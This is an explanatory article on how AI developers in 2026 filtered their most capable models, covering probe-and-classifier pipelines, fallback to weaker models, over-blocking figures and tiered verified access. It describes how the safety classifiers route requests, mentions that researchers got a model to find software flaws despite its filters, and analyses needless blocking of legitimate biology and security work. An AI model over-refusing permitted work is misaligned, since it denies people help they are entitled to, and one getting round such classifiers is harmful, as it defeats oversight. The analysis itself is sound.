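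Combining the two kinds of evidence could close the gap. If a clean account history were twice as common among legitimate users as among attackers, the total reduction would reach a factor of 120, but only if history and identity were independent. They aren't independent for an insider, because a scientist with a real post and a harmful project probably also has a long record of respectable work. The scientists in Anthropic's cases might have passed an identity check too, since Anthropic was unsure of their purpose but nobody doubted that they were scientists.

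Marshall and colleagues also distinguish verifying identity from verifying intent. They list other weaknesses of identity checks, including shared credentials, forged credentials and institutions that supervise their staff to very different standards. Even so, a verified name gives the developer someone to contact and an institution that can investigate. A ban on a verified person is also harder to escape than a ban on a random username.

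Verification also affects unverified users. In the example, the odds of harm from an unverified user rise by a factor of 2.5, because most legitimate users have moved to the verified group and almost no attackers have. A developer who applied the expected-cost rule would then refuse unverified users more often. Someone who maintains open-source software in her spare time, with no employer to vouch for her, could be refused more often than before the scheme began, even though her requests hadn't changed.

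## How developers restricted their most capable models

Anthropic combined filters with identity checks when it released its strongest models in 2026. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but filters kept it from answering many questions about computer security, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted the computer security filters for Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic says the two share the same underlying model, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the safeguards.

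Two months earlier, the company had limited the previous model in this line, Mythos Preview, to around 50 recipients, according to longform.social. In early June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its programme for those defenders. With Fable, it then gave the general public almost the same capability, except in the filtered subjects.

### The path of a flagged request

Suppose the administrator asks Fable for a working exploit for the flaw in her web server. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the September update, Anthropic describes what happens to a request like hers:

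1. A probe screens all traffic. It is a small detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It passes on anything that looks related to computer security.
2. A safeguard classifier, itself a language model, examines what the probe passed on. It combines its own reading with the probe's verdict and decides whether to block the conversation.
3. If it blocks the conversation, most of Anthropic's products send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which replies in Fable's place.

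The last step is the fallback. Anthropic says it tells users whenever this happens.

The classifier sorts security requests into four categories, which Anthropic set out in July:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, breaking out of a virtual machine | Blocks |
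| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allows many, blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allows, apart from mistakes |

The administrator's request for an exploit falls into the second category, while a question about how to install the patch would fall into the fourth. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the second category differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Since the classifier can't determine either, Anthropic blocks the whole category for the general public. Opus 4.8 might not write the exploit for her either, because it has its own security filters.

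The restrictions on biology were much broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because beneficial and harmful work can look the same. For example, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A third filter is meant to detect distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

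Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch. People can get around any safeguard some of the time, but a wide margin makes those who get slightly past the filter more likely to reach harmless material than dangerous material.

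### Why a fallback justifies more blocking

A fallback costs a legitimate user less than a refusal does, and this changes when it makes sense to block. If the weaker model is available, blocking a request loses only the difference between the two models' answers. The developer should send the request to the weaker model when the odds that it is harmful exceed

(B of the strong model − B of the weak model) / (H of the strong model − H of the weak model)

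where B is again the benefit of answering a harmless request and H the harm of answering a harmful one.

In an invented example, the strong model's answer has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100,000, while the weak model's has a benefit of 0.8 and a harm of 1,000. The strong model should then answer only if the odds of harm are below 0.2/99,000, or about 1 to 495,000. If the only alternative were a refusal, the cut-off would be 1 to 100,000. A request with odds of 1 to 200,000 should therefore get the strong model's answer if the alternative is a refusal, but the weak model's answer if that model is available.

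A developer with a good fallback should block more requests than one without, even if both have the same model and the same view of the danger, because an honest user loses only 0.2 from each block instead of 1. A fallback rate of 5% is much milder than a refusal rate of 5% if the weaker model can do most of the job. Where it can't, as with the hardest problems in drug design, the user loses nearly as much from a fallback as from a refusal.

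### How often users met the filters

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers reported much higher figures, which *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* brings together:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its index of ten tests | About 8% |
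| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Questions about biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things, and the largest difference is in subject matter. Most people use Claude for things unrelated to pathogens or exploits. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or security, and all of those sessions and no others fell back, the average would be 3%, but a biologist asking about biology would trigger the filter every time. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded came from science questions.

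Longer tasks are also more likely to trigger the classifier, because each step gives it another chance to fire. If each step had a 1% chance of triggering it, a 40-step task would have about a 33% chance of being blocked at least once. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to Opus 4.8 often happened mid-task.

The same flag had different effects depending on how people reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. Developers who connected their own programs through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* adds that even in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the notice of a switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading.

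Vals AI published Fable's scores both with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The difference is the share of questions that the filters caught and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters caught at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points.

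The gap was larger on Agents' Last Exam, a harder benchmark, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where the filters diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

None of these figures is an over-refusal rate. Anthropic's 5% includes requests that it was right to block, and the company did not say how many. Anthropic must have often blocked clearly harmless biology requests, because it promised in its August post to interrupt people less when they interpret lab results, try to understand symptoms or study biology in class. longform.social reports that early tests by security researchers suggested the computer security filters were broader than Anthropic's description implied.

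The restrictions also affected users in ways that fallback rates don't measure. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic to models of this class so that it could look for misuse spread across many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because that would have meant handing over its secret questions. A hospital or law firm with strict rules about its data might also have to avoid these models.

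### How the filters changed

The first change, a new classifier, made Fable more restrictive. On June 12 the United States government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

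By Anthropic's own account, blocking more answers gave programmers little extra safety. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The report included one program that demonstrated a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could write it, including the small Haiku 4.5. The more capable model therefore gave attackers almost no extra help. But a developer whose best model has just been taken off the market has strong reasons to block more answers, whether or not those answers would help an attacker.

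The second change loosened the restrictions. On August 7, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier works from a written set of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution, which is separate from Claude's constitution. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could then receive everyday health questions and much clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

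Fable did not become more capable between June and August, so the update is a clear case of needless blocks falling because a developer improved its filter. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how much of that material now gets through. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from better discrimination and how much from a narrower safety margin.

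Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with different rules for security work. Anyone could now use it to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which is how most software is distributed to users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It is sensible to treat access to source code as indirect evidence about who is asking, but this helps little with open-source software, where everybody has the code.

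To check for needless blocks, Anthropic took security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin while it worked on making the classifier more accurate, because Fable 5.1 has greater cyber capability. The sharpening view predicts this effect.

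On offensive cyber tasks, the filters removed almost all of the stronger model's advantage. They fired consistently on every one of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Opus 4.8 did the work. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 in this area and did not report separate cyber scores for Fable. Neither intruders nor penetration testers benefit from the newer model's skill with exploits. Anthropic advised security professionals whose work didn't run on Fable to use Opus 5 with verified access.

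The filters probably cause most of the needless blocking, since the model without them refused none of Anthropic's harmless test requests. This makes the problem easier to fix than if it came from the model's training, because Anthropic can retrain the filters without changing the model.

The trend continued with Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The model had meanwhile become more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives its score on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skills, as 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. So a stronger model does not always lead to more blocks, if the classifier improves quickly enough.

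The number of blocks may also fall because biologists learn that Fable won't help them and stop asking, in which case nobody gets more help. Anthropic's figures don't rule this out. A better test would be to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and report how often each one blocks harmless requests and allows harmful ones.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its advanced cyber functions limited to selected users, and reserved GPT-6 Cyber for vetted customers, as it had with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

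OpenAI's pairs of standard and specialised models are less informative about the effect of safeguards than Fable and Mythos, because a specialised version may have had different training as well as looser filters. The published scores also don't show which company's restricted model is stronger. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, well below Mythos 5.2, but notes that each company's score comes from different tasks.

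The best-documented change at Google in 2026 was the stricter biology filter that Marshall and colleagues found on Gemini 3.1 Pro in July. Like Anthropic's August update, it came without a new model.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

Trusted access means giving vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic's initial plan was to lift only the security filters for defenders and only the biology and chemistry filters for a small number of researchers. The security filters would still have applied to a vetted biologist, which makes sense because her credentials have no bearing on whether she should get help with exploits.

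By October the security side had grown into a scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and payment networks |
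| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

All three tiers include Mythos models. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent. Members can still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

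An individual must prove their identity for Defense Access with a physical identity document and possibly a live photograph. Red Team Access requires much more. A company with its own testing team must name the team's leader and provide evidence of its security programme and proof of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. These conditions address some weaknesses of identity checks, since a stolen or shared password is less useful to an attacker if the account only works on the company's own machines.

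The administrator would probably qualify for Defense Access, which should let her confirm that her servers are vulnerable. To have Claude write the exploit, she would need the next tier, which she couldn't join by herself. If her employer has no testing team, it would have to hire an approved firm, which would need separate permission to use Claude on clients' systems. Organisations must also promise that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. The programme establishes who the user is, but it doesn't check whether the server in a given request belongs to her.

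The rules leave out several kinds of legitimate user:

- A penetration tester who works alone can get Defense Access but not the tier that covers penetration testing.
- A new firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs to have been registered for a year and to employ at least two certified testers.
- People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply.
- Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data, with an exception for some organisations that already had an exemption.

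Biologists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the United States government. In September, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described that programme as invite-only. By November, Anthropic was telling organisations in biomedical research that they could apply for Mythos, though scientists without an institution may still be unable to get access.

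Anthropic also offers business customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest patches. Customers can use it without joining the verification programme. It gives defenders much of what they need from the strongest model without letting them direct it to write an attack. This is similar to a partial answer, but the limit comes from the product's design instead of the model's choice of words. It doesn't help people whose tasks don't fit the product or who can't afford a business plan.

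### Whether a filtered model is better than none

Anthropic's main defence of its filters is that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Programmers, lawyers and analysts would have had to use a weaker model during that time, and biologists would have been no better off, because they would have had an Opus model either way.

The argument is strong but incomplete. Outside the filtered subjects, users lose very little. Even on a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic. Unlike a flat refusal, a fallback also leaves a blocked user with a capable assistant.

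But the defence only compares a filtered release with no release, so it can't show that the filters were the right width. If Anthropic had written the more detailed rules before June instead of after, it could have launched with a narrower biology filter and might have spared students and doctors two months of fallbacks. Only the company can judge whether it had the staff and evidence to write those rules earlier.

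The comparison with no release also leaves out competition between users. A small security firm using Opus 4.8 has what it had before, but its larger rivals may now have Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in this industry, which used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. AI companies therefore help decide which defenders get the best tools. Large organisations can more easily provide audit reports, certified staff and managed devices, so careful vetting will tend to favour them even if nobody intends it to.

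Volunteers who maintain open-source software are a particular concern because many companies depend on their code. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch such software. Since October, maintainers have also been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals. Both measures followed complaints that the early programmes served a select group. They partly address that objection, but independent scientists have no equivalent.

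Nobody has published the figures needed to decide how wide the margins should be. Anthropic reports how many blocks it removed, but not how much legitimate research the remaining blocks delay or how many attacks they prevent. The number of attacks prevented may be impossible to obtain, because developers rarely learn what a blocked attacker was planning.

In early June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders have roughly that long to fix flaws before the restrictions lose most of their value. If the forecast is right, a maintainer who first became eligible for Mythos in October had two to eight months left.
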